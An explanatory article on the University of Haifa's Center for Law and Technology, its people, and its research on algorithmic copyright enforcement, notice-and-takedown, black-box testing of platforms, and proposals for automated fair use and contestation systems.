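# The Haifa Center for Law and Technology and its research on algorithms and AI

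## What is the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, and who runs it?

The Haifa Center for Law and Technology (HCLT) is a research center in the Faculty of Law at the University of Haifa, Israel. Its scholars study how the law applies to digital technology, including questions such as who is legally responsible for what people post online and how far software may take over decisions that officials and judges used to make. The center is known abroad largely for its studies of the automated systems that services such as YouTube use to find and remove material that may infringe copyright.

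The main goal of the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, according to its *About Us* page, is to promote research in law and technology and in intellectual property, which covers copyright, patents and trademarks. It also aims to get academics, innovators, policymakers and businesses talking, so that legislation on new technologies has a scientific foundation. Its members do this legal work by writing articles and books, teaching, and advising. Some publish with computer scientists, but the members do not train AI models or do technical research on AI safety.

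The University of Haifa calls its HCLT the first center in Israel to study how law and technology connect. This claim appears on an older, undated page, *The Haifa Center for Law and Technology*, but not on the center's current *About Us* page.

### Two founders, both now in Tel Aviv

Niva Elkin-Koren and Michael Birnhack founded the center in 2003. Elkin-Koren's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as founding director from 2003 to 2019, and Birnhack (2026) lists himself as co-founder and co-director from 2003 to 2007.

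Elkin-Koren had taught at Haifa since 1995, after a Stanford doctorate on copyright reform and democracy in cyberspace. Birnhack joined the faculty in 2000, according to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Michael Birnhack*, with a New York University thesis on the conflict between copyright and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Both had come to copyright through its effect on what people can say in public. The same concern explains much of the later interest in platforms, since removing a video to protect the copyright owner's property also restricts the speech of whoever posted it.

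In 2004 the two won a grant from the Israel Science Foundation, $90,000 a year for three years, to examine the privacy practices of Israeli websites. *Does Law Matter Online?*, a 2011 article that came out of this work, examined whether sites complied with privacy law. They studied what websites did, not just what the statute required, and the later Haifa work on algorithms took a similar empirical approach.

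The center took up some of its subjects early. Its first conferences included one on the law of search engines in December 2006 and another on social media and "the commodification of community" in May 2008. At a June 2009 meeting on online dispute resolution, Elkin-Koren gave a talk titled "Automated Enforcement", seven years before she published her first major article on the subject.

Birnhack left for Tel Aviv University in October 2007. Elkin-Koren stayed, served as dean of the law faculty from October 2009 to September 2012, and moved in 2020 to Tel Aviv, where she directs the Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. HCLT now lists both as "Founding Fellows". These dates matter when crediting their work, because Elkin-Koren's 2016 to 2018 articles on copyright enforcement by software date from her time at Haifa, but Birnhack published all his books on privacy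 after he left.

### A second Haifa center, for cybersecurity

The University of Haifa also has a Center for Cyber, Law and Policy (CCLP), which is easy to confuse with HCLT. Israel's National Cyber Bureau chose the university to lead CCLP, and Elkin-Koren became its founding director in 2017 while she still directed HCLT. *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*, the university's article announcing the selection, lists HCLT among the university's qualifications.

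In December 2017 the Israeli cabinet merged the bureau, the government partner, with the National Cybersecurity Authority to form the Israeli National Cyber Directorate, as Rojkes Dombe (2017) reported in *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units*. The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *About The Center* page names the directorate as the partner and describes a program centered on cybersecurity, including biometric technologies, the governance of cyberspace and the protection of critical infrastructure. The program also includes AI, so the two centers overlap, but HCLT covers subjects that CCLP mostly does not, such as patents, competition law and dispute resolution.

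HCLT and CCLP also share people. CCLP's director in December 2025, Irit Hadar, comes from information systems rather than law, but its deputy director and its scientific director both belong to HCLT's academic faculty. CCLP grants also paid for some of the research on internet-connected toys and household devices by Eldar Haber, a law professor in both centers. A single article may therefore have ties to both, so it is safest to credit its authors rather than either center.

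### Directors and researchers in 2025 and 2026

Daniel Benoliel, a scholar of intellectual property, directs HCLT. Whether Benoliel does so alone is harder to establish, because the university and the center have described Haber's position in different ways:

- In May 2025 the program for CPDP's *Generative AI in Academia*, a panel at a yearly Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, introduced Haber as co-director.
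- In December 2025 the program of the University of Haifa's *Innovation Policy Amid the Climate Crisis* (2025) conference gave Benoliel and Haber the same title, "Director".
- On Haber's faculty profile, undated but recent enough to mention a grant from 2025, the University of Haifa calls him a co-director.
- On the Haifa Center for Law and Technology's *People* page, also undated, Benoliel stands alone under "Center management" and Haber appears among the academic faculty.

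The two most likely shared the post through 2025. The *People* page may reflect a change since then, or the center may have left out Haber's second title.

Tal Zarsky is dean of the law faculty, and so heads the institution that houses the center without directing the center itself. His doctorate at Columbia University was on data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and he now works on data protection and algorithmic decisions. The center counts nine full-time faculty members. The main researchers on technology are these:

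| Researcher | Field | Other post |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Benoliel | Patents and other intellectual property, start-up law | Director of HCLT |
| Tal Zarsky | Data protection, algorithmic governance | Dean of the law faculty |
| Eldar Haber | AI, cyber law, criminal law, copyright | Member of CCLP |
| Michal Gal | Competition law in digital markets | President of the Academic Society for Competition Law |
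| Orna Rabinovich-Einy | Online and automated dispute resolution | Head of Haifa's conflict resolution program |
| Nitzan Geslevich Packin | Financial technology | Deputy director of CCLP |
| Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman | Information and cyber law | Director of the law and technology clinic |

Haber has the largest AI project among them. In 2025 the European Research Council awarded him €2 million to study the use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in criminal justice. Among younger researchers, one doctoral student works on deepfakes and digital replicas of people, and a researcher in Rabinovich-Einy's laboratory studies trust in AI within the legal system.

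The center also has many senior fellows from other universities. They include Michael Geist of the University of Ottawa, a specialist in internet law, and Ethan Katsh of the University of Massachusetts, whom the center credits with founding the field of online dispute resolution. An honorary fellow, Aya Soffer, directs IBM's research laboratory in Israel. These fellows are connected to the center but do not necessarily do research with it.

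### Teaching, networks and events

Elkin-Koren founded the center's master's program in law and technology in 2006. Current courses range from competition law to a practical class in which Haber teaches law students to write prompts and automate legal tasks. The center also offers selected students Global Technology Law and Policy, a course run with the University of Ottawa and Bocconi University in Milan and held in Canada and Israel.

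The Haifa Center for Law and Technology describes the faculty's clinic as the first of its kind in Israel (*The Law, Technology & Cyber Clinic*). The clinic's students do legal and policy work with civil society groups, public institutions and technology companies, on subjects including AI and human rights, and platforms' liability for online abuse.

HCLT belongs to the Global Network of Centers for Internet and Society, an association of academic institutions. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosts the network, and HCLT and CCLP both represent Israel in its European branch. HCLT has also run Creative Commons Israel, the local arm of an organization that publishes standard licenses authors can use to let others reuse their work. In 2006, Birnhack obtained 50,000 shekels from the Israel Internet Association for two Creative Commons projects at the center. His co-director, Elkin-Koren, had doubts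 about Creative Commons. She had called her 2004 talk on it "a Skeptical View of a Worthy Pursuit", and in 2005 she published an article on how little contracts like these licenses could do to secure a creative commons.

In May 2025, the center organized a panel in Brussels on generative AI in universities. Zarsky chaired it, and Haber spoke alongside Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two privacy specialists from industry. They discussed questions such as how to define authorship when AI drafts part of a paper, and whether scholars who delegate their writing will lose the skill of arguing.

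The December conference in Haifa was about innovation policy and climate change. Most of its sessions dealt with patents, regulation and private law, and Benoliel presented two joint papers on environmental patents. AI came up in the last of five sessions, along with climate data and cybersecurity, where one speaker discussed what AI companies should disclose about the climate effects of individual models. Under its present leadership, then, HCLT is a general center for technology law in which AI is one large subject. Its work is broader than the copyright studies alone would suggest.

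### The legal ideas behind the work on platforms

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make or enforce decisions about what people may do, see or receive, such as ranking search results or picking out welfare claims for investigation. The Haifa Center for Law and Technology's *Prof. Niva Elkin-Koren* biography describes her research as covering both "the governance of AI and governance by AI". Governance of AI refers to the rules that people make for AI systems, such as the European Union's AI Act. The Haifa studies of copyright enforcement deal with governance by AI, meaning the rules that AI systems apply to people.

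Those studies concern platforms, meaning online services that host or find other people's content. If a user uploads a pirated film to YouTube, the film's owner can sue the user, but the user may be anonymous or have no money, so YouTube is an easier target. Platform liability is the question of when a platform is legally responsible for what its users do. If platforms were always liable, few companies would host strangers' videos, so legislatures have created safe harbors, which protect a platform from liability as long as it meets certain conditions.

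The most influential safe harbor for copyright is in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute of 1998. A hosting service qualifies if it does not know about the infringement, does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the power to control, and promptly removes infringing material once it learns of it. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, but it does not have to search for infringements. European Union law protects hosts on broadly similar terms and covers illegal content of all kinds. For most matters outside intellectual property, US law goes further and protects a platform even if it ignores complaints.

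The condition about prompt removal produces the procedure that lawyers call notice and takedown. Under the American statute it runs as follows:

1. A copyright owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the allegedly infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
2. The platform removes the copy and informs the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice asserting that the removal was a mistake.
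4. The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has meanwhile gone to court.

No judge looks at the material unless somebody sues. A platform loses very little by removing a lawful video but may lose its safe harbor by leaving an unlawful one up, so a cautious company will remove material in doubtful cases. The main corrective is the counter-notice, which depends on ordinary users knowing about it and being willing to risk a lawsuit.

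Algorithmic enforcement uses software to detect possible infringement and often to decide what to do about it. YouTube's Content ID is the standard example. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the system compares each new upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, collects its advertising revenue for the owner, or only tracks its audience, depending on what the owner chose in advance. This can happen before anyone watches the video and without formal notice. The American statute does not require such a system. The European Union came closer to requiring one in 2019, when it made large content-sharing services liable unless they make "best efforts" to keep out works that owners have identified to them.

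A match shows only that two files resemble each other. It does not settle whether the copying was unlawful, because copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. In the United States the broadest such permission is fair use, and courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
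- the nature of the copyrighted work, with factual works generally more open to reuse than fiction;
- the amount of the work that the user took, and how important that part was to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the market for the original or on its value.

A film teacher might post a ten-minute lecture that includes and comments on a one-minute clip from a feature film. A court would probably call that fair. The film is a creative work, which counts against the teacher, but the purpose is educational, the clip is a small part of the film, and hardly anyone would watch the lecture in place of the film. The case would be much weaker if that minute gave away the film's ending and the teacher posted it without comment on a channel that earns money from advertising, yet the matching software would find the same minute of film in both videos.

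Israel has a similar rule. Its Copyright Act of 2007 replaced the closed list of permitted purposes inherited from British law with an open standard and four factors close to the American ones. Both of HCLT's founders were involved while the Knesset, Israel's parliament, debated the bill. Birnhack testified on fair use before its economics committee in December 2006, and Elkin-Koren represented the association of university heads there in 2006 and 2007. Birnhack was advising the same association, so neither was disinterested. Universities copy a great deal for teaching and research, so they gain from a generous exception.

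## How can outsiders find out what an algorithm does?

People whom a tax office picks for an audit, or whose videos disappear from a website, usually see the result but not the software behind it. Tal Zarsky, now Haifa's law dean, addressed government use of such software in *Transparent Predictions* (2013). The article covers tax authorities and police who use software to predict from large collections of personal records which people are breaking the law. Many critics had demanded transparency about these programs, and Zarsky asked what exactly an agency should disclose and why.

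### What a tax office could disclose

The answer depends on the stage of the work. In *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher finds Zarsky's article sprawling but adopts its division of the work into collection, analysis and use.

| Stage | What the agency could disclose | Reasons that apply best |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which records about people it gathers | Fairness, privacy |
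| Analysis | The source code, or the workings of a model simple enough to explain | Outside expertise, autonomy |
| Use | What officials do with a prediction, and how often predictions turn out wrong | Fairness, autonomy |

The fairness argument is that officials who have to show which data they use will avoid choices that would embarrass them, and that voters can punish those who don't. This could work at the collection stage, because people care which of their financial details might trigger an audit. It works badly for analysis, because few voters can judge source code and programmers aren't elected. But outside experts can improve a model only if they can see how it works, so the potential benefit of their help is a reason to disclose the analysis.

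In his second post for IEET, an institute for ethics and technology, Danaher criticizes the privacy argument most strongly, because telling people that an agency is mining their data does little for their privacy unless they can also refuse. The autonomy argument is that people have a right to know why the state is about to coerce them. A list of data sources does not give the reason, so Zarsky wanted agencies to use models that people can interpret. Danaher doubts that this is politically realistic while more complex models are expected to be more accurate.

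Zarsky also set out the case for secrecy. Suppose a tax office's software finds that charitable donations often go with tax evasion. If the office publishes this, evaders will stop donating, and some honest taxpayers may give less for fear of an audit. People can't game a trait they can't change, but publishing it can stigmatize everyone who has it. Another IEET post by Danaher recounts Zarsky's example of a statistical link between New Yorkers and tax evasion, which the public might mistake for a character flaw in every New Yorker.

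In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg respond to the worry that disclosing how an algorithm works will let people game it. They argue that people can do this only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about the algorithm. Whether they can depends on how closely the information the algorithm uses tracks what the agency wants to know, and on how easily people can change that information. If Cofone and Strandburg are right, an agency needs a specific reason for each thing it keeps secret.

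### Why disclosure may not be enough

A legislature can order its own tax office to disclose information, but private companies run most copyright enforcement online. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016), Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel, a legal scholar at HCLT and Netanya Academic College, argued that a few very large platforms now act as both police and judge. They defined accountability as the extent to which decision makers must justify their choices, answer for their actions and take responsibility for their failures.

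Perel and Elkin-Koren judged the platforms on three factors: transparency, due process and public oversight. Transparency means that outsiders can learn which material triggers the software and who makes the decision. Due process means that users hear about a removal and have some way to influence it. Public oversight means that people outside the company can check its practice as a whole. A platform could do well on one factor and fail on another, for instance by sending every user a clear notice but giving outsiders no way to tell how many lawful videos it removes.

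They found copyright enforcement deficient on all three and sorted the obstacles to improvement into technical, legal and practical ones. Code is hard to read, and a system that learns from data keeps changing. The law can also prohibit experiments that would show the public how the software behaves. According to the University of Haifa's page on the project, *Challenging The Black Box*, existing ways to get a decision reviewed, such as the American counter-notice, fail in practice.

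A year later, *Black Box Tinkering* (Perel and Elkin-Koren, 2017) went further, arguing that disclosure alone would not solve the problem. Few people read the disclosures companies already make. Companies also resist disclosing anything more useful. When Viacom sued YouTube over copyright, the court refused to order YouTube to hand over its source code. Even the code would not reveal much, because a learning system's behavior also depends on the examples it has learned from.

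Judges decide whether two works are "substantially similar" without a numerical threshold, but matching software needs one. The company therefore has to translate the legal standard into a number, and users have no say in the choice. An outsider could look for the threshold by uploading longer and longer extracts until the site blocks one. This is an example of black box tinkering, which means testing a hidden algorithm from outside by feeding it prepared inputs and recording what it does.

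*Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2020) describes two precedents for this approach, both from 2004. In each, researchers put old, copyright-free texts online and then complained about them under invented names. One team posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and complained as the "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation". The British host blocked the page at once, while the American one first asked for a statement of good faith. In the Dutch test, seven of ten internet providers removed or blocked a text from 1871. Both tests examined how staff handled complaints, whereas Perel and Elkin-Koren wanted to follow material through the whole process, starting with any automatic filter.

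### The experiment on Israeli websites

Their team ran the experiment in 2013 on local video and image sites that Israeli online forums named as the most popular for sharing files. They prepared test files with legally important differences. The videos included a clip from a protected work that systems like Content ID should recognize, and a copy of a copy that such systems might miss. Another was a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers regarded as clear fair use.

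Some files served as controls for others. For example, one clip combined harmless footage with copyrighted music, and another had only the footage. If a site blocks only the version with music, the music is the likely reason. If it blocks both, something else is the cause, perhaps the file format. The researchers also put copyright symbols on some lawful material to see whether the symbol alone made a difference.

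They then took each file through the same steps:

1. They uploaded it, and treated a failed upload as a sign of automatic filtering.
2. If the upload worked, they checked regularly whether the file stayed online.
3. If it was still there after 72 hours, they sent the site a notice alleging infringement.
4. If the site removed it, they recorded whether the site told the uploader, gave a reason, named the complainant or offered a way to dispute the removal.
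5. After two weeks they tried to upload the removed file again, to see whether the site had learned to block it.

Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in a research wiki, gives the main results:

| What the sites did | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

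The sites also removed lawful material. A quarter of the sites that hosted the toddler video took it down after a notice. A third of the image sites removed a lawful picture and a smaller share removed the infringing one, so a complaint's success evidently had little to do with its merits.

The samples were probably very small, since 12.5% is one in eight and 11% is about one in nine. If eight image sites received a notice and one complied, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate among similar sites would run from below 1% to about 53%. With samples this small, the gap between video and image sites at upload could easily be chance. The researchers also chose popular sites rather than a random sample, so the figures describe those sites in 2013 and are a poor guide to Israeli websites in general. The experiment is much better evidence that certain things happen at all, since one site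 is enough to show that a bare complaint can get a lawful home video removed.

Israeli law helps explain the inconsistency. Israel had no statute on notice and takedown, only a general rule from the courts that a host is liable if it knowingly contributes to infringement. Sites therefore had a reason to remove material after a complaint, but no detailed instructions on notifying the uploader or restoring the file. An image site that removed a picture without telling the uploader may have treated that user badly, but it did not necessarily break any rule.

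### Who sends the notices

An experiment with invented complaints cannot show who complains in real life, so Elkin-Koren worked with Sharon Bar-Ziv of HCLT and Sapir Academic College to study a random sample of 9,890 removal requests that Google Search received about pages on Israeli domains. The sample came from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, and covered May to October 2013. According to Copyright Evidence's *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright. Most of the sample complained of content that the sender called inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. IPKat (2017), an intellectual property blog, reported that Bar-Ziv mentioned parody videos and bad reviews among the targets when she presented the work at a conference in Tilburg.

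Google's copyright form is an attractive alternative to a defamation claim because it is free and can make a page very hard to find, while a defamation claim may require a lawyer and a judge. But according to Erickson and Kretschmer, a single entity sent 65% of the notices. That is close to the 66% that were unrelated to copyright, so one sender may account for most of the misuse. If so, the 66% figure is better evidence of how easily one complainant can exploit the procedure than of how senders in general behave.

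Specialist enforcement firms filed 82% of the genuine copyright requests, and private individuals filed only 1%. Software was the subject of 87% of these requests, and Microsoft was the most active sender. In 85% of cases, the infringing material was still on the original site after Google had removed the link, which Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren saw as too little enforcement. They also saw too much enforcement, since they judged about 10% of removals questionable and about 5% of the sample probably involved no infringement.

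Nobody in the sample filed a counter-notice. Many site owners may never have known about the removals, because American law does not require a search engine to tell a site's owner that it has removed a link. An Israeli owner who did know would have had to accept the jurisdiction of an American court to object. The lack of counter-notices therefore does not show that the owners accepted the removals.

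Later reports suggest that the misuse continues. Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* describes how complainants targeted Byline Times, a British investigative news site, in 2023. They copied its articles, posted the copies with earlier dates, and then claimed that the originals infringed copyright. Google lists improper requests that it refused, including one from a woman who claimed copyright in her own name to hide court records. These examples show that Google checks some requests, but because Google chose them itself, they don't show how many improper requests get through.

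The scale has also changed. Google Search processed five billion takedown requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, and took no action on roughly 3% of the reported addresses. About 35% were not yet in its index, and Google blocks such addresses in advance. Percentages from six months of Israeli notices in 2013 do not describe the 2025 requests, although the worry about careless mass complaints is stronger now than it was then.

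### The legal risks of testing

Researchers who repeat the Israeli experiment take several legal risks. Anyone who uploads a file accepts the site's terms of use, and Facebook's terms at the time barred users from doing anything "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory". A test clip disguised as an ordinary upload is intentionally misleading. Copying a protected song may also infringe copyright unless the owner agrees. An American takedown notice requires the sender to claim authority to act for the owner, which a researcher may not have. This last problem was less serious in Israel, which had no statutory form of notice.

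Perel told the Tilburg audience that tinkering might also count as unlawful computer intrusion under statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and called for a safe harbor for research. A federal court in Washington reduced that danger in 2020. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case researchers filed about tests for online discrimination, the court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not by itself a crime under the act. A platform can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

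American law separately forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. The ban exempts encryption research, but a study of content filters does not fit that exemption well. The ban should matter little to someone who uploads clips through a site's normal form, since this breaks no lock. It is a bigger threat to researchers who want to take the filtering software apart.

The experiment also deceived the staff who handled the false complaints, who had not agreed to take part in a study. Perel and Elkin-Koren's answer was to deceive people no more than the research required and to explain the purpose afterwards. Their university's ethics committee approved the experiment, and they informed the platforms when it was over. This seems fair for a small academic study, but the same safeguards are harder to extend to the wider public, whom the two researchers also encouraged to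 tinker. Members of the public have no ethics committee, and thousands of them sending test complaints would burden a small site and make its real complaints harder to handle.

### What outside tests miss

A tester sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. When an Israeli site removed a video after a notice, either software or an employee might have made the decision. Part of the experiment therefore tested how companies handle complaints, whether or not software made the decision. The result also holds only for the files the researchers thought to upload, and only until the company changes its system.

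The algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil defends testing from outside in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a reply to academics who had argued that rigorous audits of AI need access to a system's internals. She accepts that an outside audit cannot locate the faulty component, but she considers that the engineers' job. She thinks the auditor only has to establish whether the system is harming people. By that standard, someone whose lawful video disappeared has a valid complaint even if no one can explain the software.

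However, O'Neil's defense only partly supports the Haifa method. She audits with historical records of how a system treated real people, which companies provide voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. She considers this more thorough than using synthetic inputs, which were all that Perel and Elkin-Koren had. Their clips could show that a site makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how many users it affects.

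Researchers can get closer to real cases by tracking which videos disappear. Erickson and Kretschmer, with other researchers, followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube between 2011 and 2016, and 40.8% of them disappeared over four years. YouTube showed would-be viewers different messages depending on how a video had been removed, so the researchers could attribute 32.1% of the removals they measured in 2016 to the automatic system and 6.4% to manual copyright requests. This method needs no deception, but it has no controls, so it cannot isolate a cause as clearly as comparing two clips that differ only in their music.

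### Access to the platforms' own data

Platforms hold the records that would answer many of these questions. *Mandate to overblock* (Dergacheva, 2023) notes that YouTube reported reversing more than 2.2 million copyright actions in the first half of 2021 after users objected. No outside experiment could have produced that number, so disclosure can reveal more than *Black Box Tinkering* might suggest. But the number leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged.

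The European Union now gives researchers a legal route to such data. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 29, 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to free expression. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. These rules don't cover small file-sharing sites like the ones in the Israeli experiment.

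Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, sees the act as a partial move from transparency to "observability", a term from Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann. It means continuous access to data on what a platform does, rather than a one-time explanation of its algorithm. Leerssen argues that "the algorithm" has no clear boundaries, because a platform's behavior comes from many subsystems, the staff who adjust them and the users who respond. Perel and Elkin-Koren also chose to study behavior rather than code. Their method does not depend on the company's cooperation, whereas researchers using the European rules have to trust that the platform's data are complete. Test uploads could help to check that.

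Elkin-Koren has since examined this dependence on companies' own accounts in AI more generally. *Transparency by Middleware*, her paper, concerns the blind spots that arise when AI governance relies on self-reporting. The Shamgar Center (2026), which she directs in Tel Aviv, announced it for a conference at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2026. Middleware is software that sits between two other systems, so the title suggests that she wants information to come from a layer between an AI system and its users, not only from the developer.

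## How could fair use and a right to challenge be built into platforms' systems?

Outside tests can show that a site removes lawful videos, but they don't restore them. While she directed HCLT, Elkin-Koren also looked for ways to change the enforcement software. In *The New Frontiers of User Rights* (2016), she argued that courts should treat fair use as a right that users hold, not just as a defense in a lawsuit. She also wanted online enforcement systems to take fair use into account, and a lecture published the next year described how they might do so.

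### Teaching software to recognize fair use

The lecture *Fair Use by Design* (Elkin-Koren, 2017) starts from the fact that fair use depends on judges, and matching software bypasses them. Elkin-Koren argued that this had reversed copyright's default. Material used to stay available until someone proved that it infringed, but now whatever the software detects disappears unless the owner has authorized it. One of her examples is a 24-minute copyright lecture by the Harvard law professor William Fisher, which included about a minute of music for teaching purposes and was taken down after a claim by Sony Music.

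Nobody can count the fair uses that filters stop at upload. Elkin-Koren's closest figure came from an American study led by Jennifer Urban, which found a possible fair use defense in 7.3% of takedown requests.

An American appeals court had recently made the problem more pressing by holding that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a removal notice. The case began when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddlers dancing to a Prince song and Universal Music had it removed. But Google Search alone received requests to remove 558 million web addresses in 2015, far too many for people to assess one by one. Elkin-Koren concluded that only automated checks for fair use could keep up with automated notices.

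Suppose a critic posts an eight-minute review of a two-hour thriller on a channel without advertising, and talks over a 40-second clip from the film. Software might score the four fair use factors as follows, where 100 means that a factor strongly favors the critic. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Factor | What software could check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | The uploader's tags, the type of user, any advertising | 80 |
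| Nature of the work | Whether a catalog lists the film as fiction | 30 |
| Amount taken | 40 of 7,200 seconds, under 1% | 95 |
| Effect on the market | Whether the review makes money, as a rough proxy | 80 |

If purpose and market effect each count for 35%, amount for 20% and the nature of the work for 10%, the review scores 78. Suppose the critic then enables advertising. Elkin-Koren suggested that advertising could indicate commercial use, and that commercial use could serve as a proxy for market harm, so the software would count the advertising twice. If the scores for purpose and market effect both fell to 40, the total would drop to 50, even though the review would be no more of a substitute for the film than before.

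She expected machine learning to do better than fixed rules like these. Software could learn from past fair use rulings, using either the features that legal scholars had found important or clusters of similar cases that it detected. One of those scholars, Barton Beebe, studied more than 300 opinions from 1978 to 2005 and found that purpose and market effect mattered most. New rulings would keep the system up to date. But a few hundred opinions are a small training set, and probably unrepresentative, because few people go to court over a short clip in a review.

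The system would produce a probability that a use is fair. Software would screen everything first, and people would review the cases it flagged but couldn't settle. Elkin-Koren left it to the courts to decide what a probability of 34% or 69% should mean for a copyright owner who wants to send a notice. Judges would decide whether the system was reasonable, instead of whether one video was fair. They could, for instance, compare its answers with courts' own rulings and set an acceptable error rate.

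Human review could still be a large job. Urban's team thought that roughly 7% of notices might concern fair uses. At that rate, software that classified 90% of fair uses and 90% of infringements correctly would, out of a million notices, flag 63,000 fair uses and 93,000 infringements for review and miss 7,000 fair uses. Reviewers would have 156,000 items to check, about 60% of them infringements.

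### Would automated fair use still be fair use?

Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, had argued since 2001 that nobody could program fair use, and he renewed the argument after Elkin-Koren's lecture. Fair use is deliberately open-ended so that a court can consider the facts of each case afterward. A programmer has to settle many questions in advance, such as what counts as the film's market and how much weight to give 40 seconds. Software can't tell from the clip's length whether it is the most important scene in the film.

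With machine learning, programmers don't have to write such rules by hand, but Burk argues that it only detects patterns that accompanied past findings of fair use. Judges also keep developing the doctrine, so software that never changes will fall behind. Yet each update may move the software in a direction that no court has chosen.

Burk's main worry, though, was that people would come to mistake the software's version of fair use for the real one. In 1976 American publishers and educators agreed on guidelines for classroom photocopying, which allowed, for example, a complete poem of under 250 words. The guidelines never became law, and fair use often permits more. Yet employers told teachers to stay within them, and some courts treated them as a sign of what was fair. Burk also quotes a maker of video essays about film who spent a week uploading test clips to YouTube, then chose the length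 of clips and the order of shots to get past its matching system. Burk expected an official-looking fair use score to have an even stronger effect.

But the filmmaker was adapting to a system with no fair use test at all. Burk accepts that leaving fair use out of the filters would in practice reserve it for the few who can afford to litigate. Even a flawed test would be better for critics than no test if it kept most lawful reviews from being blocked. The technical objection is also weaker now that AI models can relate a critic's argument to the clip on screen.

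But this reply works only if a high score can stop a removal and a low one leaves the user no worse off than today. Elkin-Koren's proposal would also let a copyright owner who relied on a reasonable system claim to have acted in good faith, even if a judge later found the use fair. Burk's objection seems right here, because the software's errors would gain some legal protection.

### A second algorithm to argue the other side

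Burk expected any fair use software to come from platforms or copyright owners, because users lack the money to build it, and he doubted that either would look hard for lawful videos removed by mistake. Elkin-Koren's next proposal, published as *Contesting Algorithms* in 2020, would have an independent system check the platform's decisions. She modeled it on a trial, where each side presents its case. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of her 2019 Harvard talk, also titled *Contesting Algorithms*, a filter often pursues a single goal, such as removing whatever copyright owners define as infringing, and neglects fair use and free speech.

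Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023), in *Speech Contestation by Design*, describe the procedure. For the film review, again with invented scores, it would work like this:

1. The platform's system is 96% sure that the clip comes from the film and flags the review for removal.
2. Before anything disappears, a second system trained on public-interest criteria examines the review and gives it a 78% chance of being lawful.
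3. Because the systems disagree, the platform postpones the removal. If they had agreed, it would have gone ahead.
4. A formula or a human reviewer settles the conflict. Here a reviewer sees that the critic is discussing the clip and keeps the review online.
5. Both systems learn from the outcome, so the platform's system becomes less likely to flag similar reviews.

The fourth step is hard to automate because the two scores measure different things. The platform's 96% is the estimated chance that the clip is a copy, and the other system's 78% is the estimated chance that the copying is lawful, so both can be right. A formula that favored the higher number would delete the review for containing a clear copy. The formula would instead need a threshold, such as keeping everything with at least a 60% chance of being lawful, and choosing that threshold would be a policy decision.

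Delay is another drawback. A pirated film might stay up while the systems give conflicting results, and even an hour's wait could destroy most of a live football match's value to its owner. The procedure also checks only what the platform wants to remove, so it doesn't help someone whose harasser the platform wrongly leaves alone.

Elkin-Koren and Perel intended the method for more than copyright. They discuss Manny Marotta, a history graduate who ran accounts reporting the events of 1921 as if they were news. When he posted about Hitler becoming leader of the Nazi party, Instagram automatically removed the post and then rejected his appeal. A court would have heard arguments about the post's educational value, and the public could have criticized its ruling.

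In Elkin-Koren and Perel's view, contestability, the practical ability to challenge an automated decision and have it changed, therefore has to cover the rule as well as the individual post. If the two systems kept disagreeing about historical photographs, outsiders could learn something about Instagram's rule that a single appeal would not reveal.

It is less clear who would run the second system. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest that civil society organizations or the judiciary could supply its norms, and that there might be several systems reflecting different values. The law would require platforms to consult these systems, or reward platforms that did. Because the law would not dictate the result, they think it would interfere less with free speech than one specifying which posts platforms must keep.

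They do not settle who would pay for the second system. A platform that chose and paid for its own could pick a lenient one, and a government that ran the system would gain influence over what people may say. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge removals before independent dispute bodies that national regulators certify. Platforms bear most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. A similar rule could make platforms fund the second system without letting them choose who builds it.

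### Separating law enforcement from business

*Separation of Functions for AI* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2020), written while Elkin-Koren was still at Haifa, addresses a further problem with platforms' own filters. The American Constitution restricts government censorship but generally leaves private companies free to choose what they publish. A large platform acts partly as a private company, recommending videos to make money, and partly like a government, removing illegal material that the state wants gone. When one AI system does both with the same data and labels, commercial aims can influence decisions about what is legal.

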